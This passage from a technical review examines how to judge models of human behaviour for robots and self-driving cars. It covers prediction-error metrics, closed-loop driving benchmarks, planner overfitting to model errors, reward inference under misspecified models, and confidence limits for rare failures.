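In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) tested how much the source of the data matters. In their simulation, a robot car drives in the middle lane of three, with slow trucks ahead in the middle and right lanes and a human driver behind. The robot gets the highest reward if it merges into the left lane in front of the human, who will slow down to make room.

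They compared two kinds of human model. The structured model assumes that the driver maximises a reward made up of known features, such as staying in the lane and avoiding other cars, and it learns only how much each feature matters to the driver. The black-box model is a neural network that predicts the driver's actions without this assumption. Both started with data on a person driving alone.

The robot merged well with the structured model after training on drives in which it had only kept a constant speed near the human, but it did not learn to merge with the black-box model trained on the same data. Repeatedly driving with the black-box model and retraining it on the results also failed. The model at first predicted that the human would not react, so the robot let the human pass, and the new data never included a human making room. The black-box model caught up only when trained on data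 from a robot that already drove optimally, and it needed about ten times as much data as the structured model.

Collecting data with the agent in use doesn't always correct a model's errors. If the model underestimates how well a plan would work, the agent won't try it, so the new data can't correct the error. The structured model avoided this problem because it correctly assumed that people avoid collisions.

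Swamy's team then changed the simulated human so that the structured model was wrong in various ways. In one version, the human drove aggressively and tried to stay in front of the robot, but the structured model predicted that this driver would slow down. The robot's planner planned only a few steps ahead, so it used this prediction and merged in front. With a correct prediction, merging would not have been the best choice over those few steps, but it worked out better over the whole drive. The model's error happened to make up for the planner's short horizon. The robot with the black-box model did not improve with more data.

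The benefit was luck, and Swamy and colleagues warn that in another task, a wrong model and a short horizon could be an especially bad combination. The benefit also depends on how they weighed progress against safety in the robot's reward. All the humans in the study were programs, and for the first comparison the researchers built the human to match the structured model's assumptions exactly. The results are therefore weak evidence of which kind of model would work better with real drivers, but they show that the value of a prediction depends on the planner that uses it.

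### Prediction error and driving performance

Driving researchers call a human model a predictor when it forecasts the paths of other road users. The usual score is average displacement error (ADE), the average distance between the predicted and actual positions:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{(x_t-\hat x_t)^2+(y_t-\hat y_t)^2}$$

Here $(x_t, y_t)$ is the actual position at time $t$ and $(\hat x_t, \hat y_t)$ is the predicted one. If a prediction is off by 0, 1 and 5 metres at three successive moments, its ADE is 2 metres. Many predictors produce several possible paths, and a variant called minADE scores only the one closest to the actual path. Neither score measures whether the error matters for the agent's driving. A prediction that is 2 metres off gets the same ADE whether the other car actually moves into the agent's lane or away from it.

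Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether predictors with a lower average displacement error (ADE) lead to better driving. They trained eight predictors, ranging from a rule that everyone keeps their current velocity to large neural networks, on traffic recorded in a simulator. They then used each predictor to help drive a car in the same simulator, in 50 scenarios per experiment. They used two planners, a simple one that relied on a single predicted path to avoid collisions and DESPOT, which allowed for uncertainty and for other people's reactions to the car. The driving score combined safety (how often the car came within a metre of someone), average speed and smoothness.

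ADE on the recordings did not correlate significantly with the driving score for either planner. With DESPOT, the car tended to drive better with predictors that had larger errors, though this could be chance. The researchers then measured ADE during the drives themselves, when each predictor's forecasts affected the car and so the traffic around it. This time, lower error went with better driving for both planners. They attribute most of the mismatch between ADE on the recordings and driving performance to the car's effect on traffic (77.0% with the simple planner and 70.3% with DESPOT).

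These percentages can't be added together, because they compare changes in a correlation coefficient and the changes for different factors overlap. By the same calculation, allowing for several possible paths accounts for 70% of the mismatch with the simple planner, which brings the total for the two factors above 100%. The total mismatch appears to be the distance from a perfect correlation of −1. If so, the correlation during the drives was about −0.77 with the simple planner and only −0.51 with DESPOT, which isn't strong evidence with eight predictors. Bad driving can also make the surrounding traffic harder to predict, so the correlation may partly reflect the effect of driving on prediction error.

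### Accurate predictions can arrive too late

In those tests, the simulator waited for the planner to finish. To find out how much speed matters, Tran and colleagues also ran DESPOT with limited time. DESPOT needs many predictions for each decision, so a slow predictor leaves it less time to compare plans. The table shows the driving scores for five of the eight predictors.

| Predictor | Time per prediction | Score in real time | Score with 10 times as long | Score with 30 times as long |
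|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM (small neural network) | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT (larger neural network) | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| Nearest neighbours (copies similar recorded paths) | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

In real time, the two simplest rules did best and the slowest method did worst. When given 30 times as long, the small neural network slightly outperformed the constant-velocity rule. These times come from the researchers' own computers, and faster hardware would change them. But a developer who compares predictors only on recordings would not notice that one is too slow, because each predictor can take as long as it needs in those tests.

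### Simulated traffic is a model too

The other road users in this study were programs, so the simulator was itself a model of human behaviour. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated traffic still differs from real traffic. Their results show that a car's effect on other road users can stop a model's accuracy on recorded behaviour from predicting driving performance, but not how large this effect is on real roads.

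*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests how well learned traffic models respond when a self-driving car departs from its recorded behaviour. It contains 2,636 scenes built from real drives, in which the car does something new, such as turning another way or stopping. These manoeuvres put pressure on the surrounding traffic but leave the other vehicles a reasonable way to avoid a crash. When the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, at least one collided with the car in 83% of scenes.

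The learned models did much better than that, but much worse than in the usual test. In the usual test, the model controls every vehicle, including the self-driving car, so its prediction of what that car will do always comes true. Under those conditions, a model called SMART caused 0.0125 collisions with the car per scene. When the car followed its own path instead, SMART caused 0.1419, about 11 times as many. Some of the increase must come from the choice of difficult manoeuvres, which would also cause some trouble for human drivers.

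The ranking of the models also changed. MTR predicted the recordings less accurately than another model, CTG (an ADE of 2.55 metres compared with 1.94), but it caused fewer collisions when the car departed from the recording (0.15 per scene compared with 0.62). Zhang and colleagues also found that models generally reacted better if they updated their predictions more than once a second, because each update took account of the car's actual movements.

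Some researchers avoid simulated reactions when they test a car's own planning. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses reactive traffic for training but replays recorded traffic for testing, so that faults in the simulated traffic don't affect the result. Replay makes tests easier to compare, but it removes the human response that causes the problem. *ReactDrive* (2026) instead had people judge generated videos of traffic responding to a given manoeuvre. They preferred ReactDrive's reactions to those of five other systems in 96.0% of 623 comparisons. Such judgements can test responses that no recording contains, although a reaction can look plausible without being what a driver would do.

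### Mismatch without any human response

Accuracy on recordings can be misleading even when people don't respond to the agent. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) paired several predictors with two planners and replayed recorded traffic, so nobody reacted to the car. One planner used only the most likely predicted path, and the other prepared for several. The researchers chose 50 scenes in which the car's path crossed or merged with someone else's. Each scene was scored from 0 to 1, and scored 0 if the car was at fault in a collision.

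| Predictor | Error on recordings (minADE, metres) | Score, one path | Score, several paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 0 | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.53 | 0.693 | 0.836 |
| MTR | 0.60 | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| AutoBot | 0.60 | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| AutoBot-Mini | 1.20 | 0.580 | 0.805 |
| Simple rules of motion | 2.23–3.89 | 0.697 | 0.748 |

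MTR-Mini, which has 86% fewer parameters than MTR, had a larger error on the recordings but the best score of any real predictor with the second planner. The difference in score is small, since a single collision can change the average by 0.02. The choice of planner mattered more. With the one-path planner, even perfect foresight led to collisions in 12% of scenes, and simple rules did as well as MTR. With the second planner, the learned predictors were clearly better than the rules.

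Five of the six learned predictors were less accurate in these scenes than on ordinary recordings. Wayformer's error, for example, rose from 0.50 to 0.87 metres. Bouzidi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difficulty of the scenes, though the car's behaviour may have contributed. They also suggest that the one-path planner performed worse when the most likely path kept changing from moment to moment. Tran's team found only a weak link between such instability and driving performance, so its importance may depend on the planner.

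Lower error on recordings can still indicate fewer failures in use if the models being compared are otherwise alike. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) reports that, in a single family of models of different sizes, both loss on recordings and failures in simulated driving fell as training compute increased. The paper suggests that earlier studies found no such link because they compared models with different designs and training objectives. However, its failures included drives in which the car made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. This criterion favours models that imitate people well, so some link with loss on recordings was to be expected.

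How well a test on recorded data predicts performance in use also depends on what it measures. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for complete driving systems, which plan the car's own path. The distance between the planned path and the human driver's path did not reliably predict scores in interactive simulation (a rank correlation of −0.36 across seven systems, where −1 would be perfect). A score based on whether the planned path avoids collisions, stays on the road and makes progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems, even though it uses replayed traffic. One very cautious system came third on that score but fifth in the simulation, which deducts points for driving too slowly. The correlations are rough because they cover so few systems, but a recorded-data test seems more useful when it measures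 the consequences of a plan and not just its resemblance to human driving.

Better scores on recordings may not lead to better driving in dangerous situations. *LaWanle* (2026) cites a benchmark with 28 kinds of safety-critical events in which they did not reliably do so. The best of 20 learned systems handled 62% of the cases, compared with 81% for a planner with hand-written rules. In calmer traffic, a simple predictor may be enough. *INTERACT* (2026) notes that predictions that ignore the car's influence on others can work well when that influence is small, because they avoid the errors of a learned model of interaction.

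### Scoring accuracy and diversity together

Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, propose a score that changes with the situation. On a quiet motorway, a planner mostly needs an accurate forecast. At a busy junction, it may be more useful to know all the ways in which another car could move. They train a classifier to estimate the probability $P_c$ that a scene is critical, and then calculate

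$$\text{score} = P_c \cdot D - (1-P_c)\cdot \text{ADE}$$

$D$ measures diversity, or how widely the predicted positions spread out, and is proportional to the area of an ellipse fitted around them. The more critical the scene, the more the score rewards diversity and the less it penalises error.

They tested the score on 9,059 scenes with three learned predictors and one planner. In the table, a positive correlation means better scores went with better driving.

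| Score | MTR | AutoBot | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE (lower error counts as better) | −0.34 | −0.37 | −0.40 |
| Diversity alone | −0.59 | +0.61 | −0.59 |
| Combined score | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.18 |

Lower error was associated with worse driving for all three predictors. Diversity alone correlated strongly with driving performance, but the direction depended on the predictor. Only the combined score correlated positively for all three, and the correlation was weak. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7% of the variation in driving performance, and one of 0.18 for about 3%.

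These correlations compare scenes for the same predictor rather than comparing predictors, which could explain the surprising result for ADE. On a fast, open road, a small error in predicted speed quickly becomes a large error in position, but the car still makes good progress. A score can therefore correlate with how easy a scene is to drive without showing which predictor is best, so a developer would still need to test the car with each predictor.

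Another weakness of the diversity term is that, in a scene the classifier labels critical, a predictor can improve its score by spreading its paths further apart, even if none of them is close to what the other driver does. Da and colleagues suggest capping the spread at the distance a vehicle could physically travel. That would rule out impossible paths, but a predictor could still improve its score by including possible paths that drivers almost never take.

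## When do rare errors matter more than average accuracy?

Rare errors matter more than average accuracy when each one does enough harm to outweigh many common errors, or when the agent's own choices make them more frequent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car has 1,000 encounters with other drivers, of which 990 are routine and 10 are critical, such as close merges. Model A mispredicts the other driver in 5% of encounters of each kind. Model B does so in 1% of routine encounters and 50% of critical ones. On average, A makes 50 errors and B makes 14.9, so B is more accurate overall (98.5% compared with 95%).

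If a routine error does 1 unit of harm and a critical error does $C$ units, the expected total harm is $49.5 + 0.5C$ for A and $9.9 + 5C$ for B. B does 39.6 units less harm on routine encounters but makes 4.5 more critical errors, so it is worse when $C$ exceeds $39.6/4.5 = 8.8$.

| Cost of a critical error | Total cost with A | Total cost with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 14.9 |
| 8.8 | 53.9 | 53.9 |
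| 50 | 74.5 | 259.9 |
| 500 | 299.5 | 2,509.9 |

The threshold also depends on how common critical encounters are. If only 1 encounter in 10,000 is critical, the threshold rises to about 889, so B is the better choice even when a critical error is as bad as 500 ordinary ones. If the car drives so assertively that 1 encounter in 10 is critical, the threshold falls to 0.8. B is then worse even if all errors are equally bad, because its overall accuracy has dropped to 94.1%.

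### What a prediction error costs

In a longer interaction, the cost of an error depends on what happens afterwards. A standard result in reinforcement learning, the performance difference lemma, makes this precise. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) states it for any two policies in the same environment. Here, the two policies are the person's real behaviour and the human model, and the agent counts as part of the environment because its own policy is fixed:

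$$J - \hat J = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s_t}\left[\sum_a \big(\pi_H(a \mid s_t) - \hat\pi_H(a \mid s_t)\big)\,\hat Q_t(s_t,a)\right]$$

As in the previous section, $J$ is the true expected total reward over $T$ steps, $\hat J$ is the forecast, $\pi_H$ is the person's true policy and $\hat\pi_H$ is the model. The situation at step $t$ is $s_t$, and $\mathbb{E}_{s_t}$ is an average over the situations that the agent and the real person actually reach at that step. The inner sum runs over the person's possible actions $a$. The last term, $\hat Q_t(s_t,a)$, is the forecast total reward from step $t$ onwards if the person does $a$ now and then behaves as the model predicts. The formula holds when the model is wrong only about the person, not about the rest of the environment.

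The kitchen example from the start of the report has a single step. The person fetches a plate 65% of the time, but the model says 55%. If the agent fetches a plate too, the team earns 2 points, and if the person adds the onion instead, it earns 10. The formula gives

$$(0.65-0.55)\times 2 + (0.35-0.45)\times 10 = -0.8$$

so the forecast is 0.8 points too high. If the agent adds the onion, the two outcomes are worth 6 and 4 points, and the same prediction error makes the forecast only 0.2 points too low. The error matters four times as much for one plan as for the other, because more depends on what the person does.

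Adding the same number to every forecast value changes nothing, since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so only the differences between the values matter. If the person's next action makes no difference to the outcome, even a completely wrong prediction of it does no harm. In general, a situation contributes at most the total variation distance between the true and predicted probabilities, multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest forecast values. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of bound for models of a whole environment. The previous section's bound on how errors grow over time was looser because it assumed that any error could lose all the remaining reward.

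An error in predicting a person's choice matters more when the situation comes up often with this agent and when the outcome depends heavily on that choice. Log loss on recordings weights situations by how often they appear in the recordings and does not account for how much the outcome depends on the choice.

A developer with recordings of the agent and real people can use the formula to find the errors that matter most. At each step, they take the forecast value of what the person did and subtract the average forecast value under the model's probabilities. The sum of these differences in each round, averaged over many rounds, approaches $J - \hat J$. The model is too optimistic in situations where the difference is usually negative. Examining these situations separately is useful because optimistic and pessimistic errors can cancel out in the total.

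### Why planning finds optimistic errors

The formula applies to an agent with a fixed policy, but a planner uses the model to choose what to do. Let $J_b$ be the true value of the best available plan and $J_c$ the true value of the plan that the agent chooses, with $\hat J_b$ and $\hat J_c$ as the forecasts. The agent chose the plan with the highest forecast, so $\hat J_c$ is at least $\hat J_b$, and therefore

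$$J_b - J_c \;\le\; (J_b - \hat J_b) + (\hat J_c - J_c)$$

The first bracket is how much the model underrates the best plan, and the second is how much it overrates the chosen one. These two errors give the factor of two mentioned in the previous section, which *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) also derives.

An agent that chooses the plan with the highest forecast tends to overrate the plan it chooses. Suppose several plans are equally good, and each forecast has an independent, normally distributed error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. The plan with the highest forecast is then the one with the largest overestimate, which averages 1.5 points if there are 10 plans, 2.5 points if there are 100 and 3.2 points if there are 1,000. Similarly, a driving model might be right about nearly every gap in traffic but wrongly expect drivers to give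 way at one unusual kind of gap. A planner looking for the fastest way to merge will choose that kind of gap whenever it appears. The effect is small if the plans differ in true value by much more than the forecast errors.

Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call this planner overfitting and reduce it by restricting the plans that the agent considers. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether a developer could avoid it altogether. The paper calls a model exploitable if it ranks any two policies in the wrong order. It proves that when the set of possible policies is large, essentially every imperfect model is exploitable, unless the model ranks all policies correctly or rates them all the same. The result is about models of an environment, but it should also concern developers of human models,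 because an agent's partner is part of its environment. However, the paper only proves that some pair of policies is in the wrong order. The two may be almost equally good, and the planner may never choose between them.

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured how much damage a planner can do with a model of people's preferences. Their model learned from people's comparisons of short clips of a simulated robot and predicted which behaviour people would prefer. At each step, the planner made 256 variations on a behaviour clone's plan, scored them with the model and carried out a weighted average of them. A "harder" search gave more weight to the top-scoring plans.

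Across the experiments, harder search with learned reward models cut the true return by up to 76%, although the models correctly predicted between 75% and 97% of the comparisons kept out of training. For a running robot, harder search lowered the return from 480 to 262 when the learned model supplied the score, but raised it from 884 to 980 when the true reward did. The effect was even greater for a robot arm, which opened a drawer in all 20 runs with the gentlest search and in none of 20 with harder search. The arm's model had learned from 300 comparisons by one of the researchers, who agreed with the true ranking in 97.6% of the pairs where they had a preference.

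Bakshi and Bose explain this with a bound similar to the one above. The planner's forecast of how much it gains by searching can be wrong by at most the spread of the model's errors across the plans it is considering, multiplied by a number that grows as the planner concentrates on fewer plans. That number is about 16 when the planner puts all its weight on the best of 256 plans. An error that affects every plan equally does no harm. Accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't measure the spread of errors on the planner's own plans, so it is a poor guide to how hard the agent can safely search.

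The safest remedy tested was to estimate that spread from 100 ranked pairs of the planner's own plans and limit the search accordingly. On two robot-arm tasks, the agent then achieved 86–94% of the clone's return, so it would still have done better to follow the clone without planning. Collecting labels on the behaviour the planner produced helped most. Model error doesn't explain every loss, because searching harder also worsened the results of a hopping robot that planned with the true reward.

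Stronger optimisation doesn't always exploit a model's errors more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners in a simulated navigation task by subtracting the return each plan actually received from the return it predicted. All the planners overestimated their returns by similar amounts (2.05 to 2.19 with the shortest planning horizon). The paper found no evidence that combining a gradient-based optimiser with random sampling exploited the model more than sampling alone. To make the same comparison with a model of human behaviour, developers only need to record the agent's predicted and actual returns.

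### When small errors mislead an agent about what people want

Some agents also use a human model in reverse, inferring a person's goal from their actions and then pursuing that goal themselves. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate the model has to be for this to work. They represent the person's goal as a set of numbers $\theta$, one of which might be the value of reaching a certain place. The agent's model $\tilde\pi(a \mid s;\theta)$ gives the probability that someone with goal $\theta$ would take action $a$ in state $s$, and the agent picks the $\theta$ that makes the observed actions most likely.

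Their first result applies to any task with continuous actions, where the person can choose any value within a range. However small the limit on the model's error, there is a possible person whose behaviour the model predicts within that limit in every situation and for every goal, but whose goal the agent gets badly wrong. The squared distance between the inferred goal and the true one is more than half the largest possible.

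In their example, a person chooses one number from 0 to 1, and $\theta$ also lies between 0 and 1. A person with a low $\theta$ prefers low numbers, and one with a high $\theta$ prefers high numbers. The agent sees someone choose 1 and infers that $\theta$ is close to 1. In fact, $\theta$ is close to 0, but this person greatly overvalues a tiny range of numbers around 1. The range is so narrow that the model's probabilities are almost correct overall, but the one action the agent observes falls where they are wrong.

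Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the person's bias has to fall exactly on the actions in the data and spare almost identical ones. Their second result rules them out with two assumptions:

- Only one goal fits the data best under the person's true policy.
- Both the true policy and the model are strongly log-concave in $\theta$. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against $\theta$, curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount $c$.

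The second assumption means that an action can't become less attractive as $\theta$ rises and then more attractive again. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, making chocolate more rewarding never leads them to choose vanilla. Under these assumptions,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2\right] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\right]$$

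Here $\theta^*$ is the true goal, $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred goal and $\pi^*$ is the person's true policy. The average on the left is over possible data sets, and the average on the right is over the situations the person visits.

With plenty of data, the model's log loss at the true goal is higher than the lowest possible log loss by exactly the KL divergence, so switching to another goal can't reduce it by more than that. Log-concavity means that the log loss at a distance $x$ from the best-fitting goal is at least $\tfrac{c}{2}x^2$ higher than at the best-fitting goal. So if the true goal is at distance $x$, $x^2$ can't be more than $2/c$ times the KL divergence.

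The bound uses the average divergence, so a model that is accurate on average is good enough here. However, the bound on the squared distance between the inferred and true goals is linear in the divergence, so developers have to cut the divergence to a quarter to halve the guaranteed distance.

Hong and colleagues checked the pattern in two kinds of task. In three small grid worlds, the agent had to infer how much a simulated person valued a distant goal. The person either underestimated the risk of slipping off course or cared too much about immediate rewards. In a game where the player lands a spacecraft, the agent had to infer the position of the landing pad from the actions of a simulated player who misjudged the power of the engines or was still learning. In all these cases, the error in the inferred goal grew at most in proportion to the model's divergence.

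They then collected landings from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. A clone trained on these landings simulated the person, and the researchers moved the agent's model step by step from near-optimal play towards the clone. The inferred position of the pad became more accurate as the model approached the clone. This is encouraging, but each step brought the model closer to the clone in every situation at once, whereas training a model on more data may correct its errors in common situations and leave those in rare ones.

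The log-concavity assumption can also fail in ordinary tasks. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They warn that someone who relies on the bound in such a case could make a very bad inference without knowing it. Even a small error in the goal may have serious consequences, because in some environments a slight disagreement about rewards leads to very different behaviour, so they measured the error in the goal rather than the agent's performance.

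Larger errors in the model can make inference useless. *Human irrationality* simulated people with a range of biases and compared different assumptions an agent could make about them. When the agent treated a biased person as noisily rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they don't plan far enough ahead to notice a larger one. An agent that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the small reward must be worth nearly as much as the large one. In many cases, the agent did much better when it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, so a model with the right structure may not need much precision.

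### Wrong assumptions about people's options

A model can also be wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper, bigger bag. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

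The experiments tested different kinds of mismatch in four simulated grid worlds with patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route available to them, and the robot inferred how much the person disliked lava and long routes. Regret is how much less reward the robot earned than one that knew the person's real options. Reaching the goal was worth 2 points. The table gives the average regret over 24 trials for each kind of mismatch.

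| Who has the best route among their options? | How the robot's assumed options differ from the real ones | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Some real options missing | 0.04 |
| Both | Extra options | −0.04 |
| Both | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| Only the robot's list | Extra options | 0.228 |
| Only the robot's list | Some missing, some extra | 2.059 |

The last kind of mismatch was about nine times as harmful as the next worst. If the person has at least two options, it is the only kind in which their choice can be the worst on the robot's list. Suppose the person can demonstrate only two bad routes and picks the one with slightly less lava. If the robot's list leaves out the other bad route and includes shorter routes with less lava, the person's choice is the longest route on the list and has the most lava. The robot then infers that the person likes long routes and lava.

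The median regret was zero for every kind of mismatch, so a typical trial did no harm. In the worst group, a few very bad trials, including one with a regret of 24.7, raised the mean to 2.059. That mean is very uncertain, with a standard error of about 1.3 (a standard deviation of 6.4 over 24 trials). The options were also mostly random and not based on what real people overlook. In one further test, the simulated person had the plausible habit of considering only routes that ended at the goal, which led to a regret of 0.666.

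Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err on the side of assuming that people have many options. That makes the worst mismatch less likely, but it wouldn't help in the peanut example, because the robot's list already includes everything the shopper noticed and its mistake is to think that they noticed more. If the robot knew that the shopper had seen only one bag, it would correctly infer nothing from the purchase.

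### When average accuracy is enough

If all errors do about the same harm, the total harm is proportional to the number of errors, and the model with the lowest error rate in use is the best choice. This is roughly true when an interaction has many small steps and people can easily undo mistakes. In an Overcooked kitchen, an agent that wrongly expects its partner to step aside usually loses a few of the 400 steps. In the formula, the forecast values of the person's actions are close together, so no single prediction matters much.

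Developers can sometimes tell in advance that an error will do little harm. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) considers an AI assisting someone whose beliefs improve over time. If the AI misjudges how fast the person learns, the resulting error is proportional to the misjudgement times the square of the person's initial mistake. A rough estimate of learning speed is therefore fine for someone who starts out nearly right. If the initial mistake is three times as large, the same misjudgement produces an error nine times as large.

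Scarce data is another reason to use an average. In the example with 1,000 encounters, the overall error rates use all of them, but the critical error rates depend on only 10. Over 10 encounters, models with error rates of 5% and 10% will both usually make one error or none. Giving critical errors a weight of 500 adds no information about them and makes the score noisier, because one critical error, which may be bad luck, then counts ten times as much as all of model A's routine errors together. Estimating a rare error rate better requires other methods, which the next section covers.

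An average can also be the better predictor of overall performance. Wang and colleagues compared eight driving systems and found that the progress part of the recorded-data score had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the score in interactive simulation, while the collision part had a correlation of only 0.45. But the simulation score rewards progress as well as safety, so these correlations don't show that the collision score is less important to a developer who mainly wants to prevent crashes.

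### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

Between a plain average and a separate test of rare cases, there are measures that give more weight to errors that would change what the agent does. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, multiply the prediction error for each road user by a weight:

$$\text{weighted error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, e_i$$

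Here $e_i$ is an ordinary error, such as the average displacement error (ADE), for road user $i$, and $n$ is the number of road users. The weight $w_i$ depends on how sensitive the car's plan is to the prediction for road user $i$. The researchers measure this sensitivity by how much a cost function changes when the predicted position shifts slightly. They fit the cost function to recordings of human drivers, and it adds up penalties for leaving the lane, steering or accelerating hard, and coming close to other road users now or in the predicted future.

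In one of their simulations, a car approaches another vehicle head-on. Two predictions of the other vehicle's path have the same average displacement error, but in the first the vehicle veers into the car's way, and in the second it steers clear. The first prediction has a sensitivity of 0.90 and the second 0.21, compared with 0.57 for the path the vehicle actually took. Each prediction's error is multiplied by a weight of 1 plus any amount by which its sensitivity exceeds that of the actual path. The weights are therefore 1.33 and 1, which makes the first prediction's weighted error about a third higher.

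This version penalises false alarms more than missed dangers, which is a serious drawback. The second prediction wrongly shows the oncoming vehicle steering clear. It gets no extra penalty, although a car that relied on it might react too late. A planner also tends to choose plans that rely on optimistic errors like this. Basing the weight on the higher of the prediction's sensitivity and the real path's would at least count both kinds of error.

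Ivanovic and Pavone also applied the sensitivities to real traffic from Boston and Singapore. The nearest road users, such as pedestrians on the pavement, often mattered little to the car's plan, so distance is a poor substitute for sensitivity. A prediction model called Trajectron++ did best on the vehicles that mattered most, which a plain average would not have shown. However, the experiments did not test whether predictors with a lower weighted error lead to better driving.

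A more direct approach is to plan once with the predictions and once with what really happened, then measure how much the two plans differ. Planning KL divergence, an earlier measure for object detectors, does this with one particular planner. Ivanovic and Pavone object that the result then depends on that planner, so it is hard to tell whether the detector or the planner is at fault. This is a good reason to avoid such a measure in a public benchmark. But the dependence is useful to a developer who has already chosen a planner, because Bouzidi and colleagues found that the same predictions can work well with one planner and badly with another.

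## How can rare errors be measured when data on them are scarce?

A run of tests without a failure does not show that the failure rate is zero. Suppose an agent fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, so the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

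If a system has no failures in n independent trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons whose patients have not yet had a particular complication. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one trial fails.

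Studies with people are far smaller. If 20 people try an agent and nothing goes wrong, the exact limit on its failure rate is 14%. In the previous section's example, only 10 of 1,000 encounters were critical. A model that gets all 10 right could still be wrong in up to 26% of such encounters. The trials also have to be independent. The 30,000 steps in 75 kitchen games of 400 steps each don't count as 30,000 trials, because the steps within a game depend on one another.

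*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that when upper limits on failure rates for several situations are combined, the pessimism in each limit adds up. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 trials in each of ten equally common situations and sees no failures. The limit for each situation is 1 in 1,000, so the average is also 1 in 1,000, but pooling all 30,000 trials gives a limit of 1 in 10,000.

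### Scoring unusual cases separately

Researchers can get more data on unusual cases by collecting them deliberately and scoring them separately. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, used 151 scenes from a Waymo collection of difficult driving situations. Annotators compared each of three planners' chosen paths with the human driver's path and judged whether the planner's choice added a danger. AI agents and human reviewers then checked these judgements.

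| Planner | Average distance from the human path over 5 seconds (metres) | Scenes with an added danger |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 | 65% |
| VMA | 2.46 | 53% |
| RAP | 2.62 | 51% |

The planner that stayed closest to the human path added dangers most often. With 151 scenes, each percentage has a standard error of about four points, so the gap between VMA and RAP could easily be due to chance. The researchers also left out scenes where the future was obviously uncertain, to make the judgements more consistent. That probably removed many of the scenes where people's behaviour is hardest to predict.

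A separate score for unusual cases depends on which cases count as unusual. *AMEND* (2024) points out that if a model's errors define the hard cases, a different model may give a different list. Sun and colleagues measured this for two planners, Poutine and RAP, by dividing the number of scenes on both planners' lists by the number on either. The worst tenth of scenes by distance from the human path overlapped by 56%, and the worst tenth by human ratings by 25%. The scenes with an added danger overlapped by 73%, which they take as evidence that their labels identify difficult scenes more reliably. But each list of scenes with an added danger contains more than half of all scenes, so random lists of the same size would overlap by about 40%, compared with 5% for random tenths.

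A list of one model's worst cases also makes other models look better than they are. Some cases are on the list partly by chance, and another model's errors on them will usually be smaller. *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026) sorted scenes by the errors of three existing predictors and then applied a correction. The worst tenth improved by 9 to 19 times the average, and most other scenes hardly changed. An overall average would have almost hidden this gain, though the sorting may account for part of it. It is safer to choose cases by features of the situation, such as a small gap between cars, before running any model.

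### Averaging the worst outcomes

A tail average uses each model's own worst results instead of a fixed list. If $e_{(1)}$ is the largest error, $e_{(2)}$ the next largest and so on, the average over the worst $m$ cases is

$$\text{tail average} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} e_{(i)}$$

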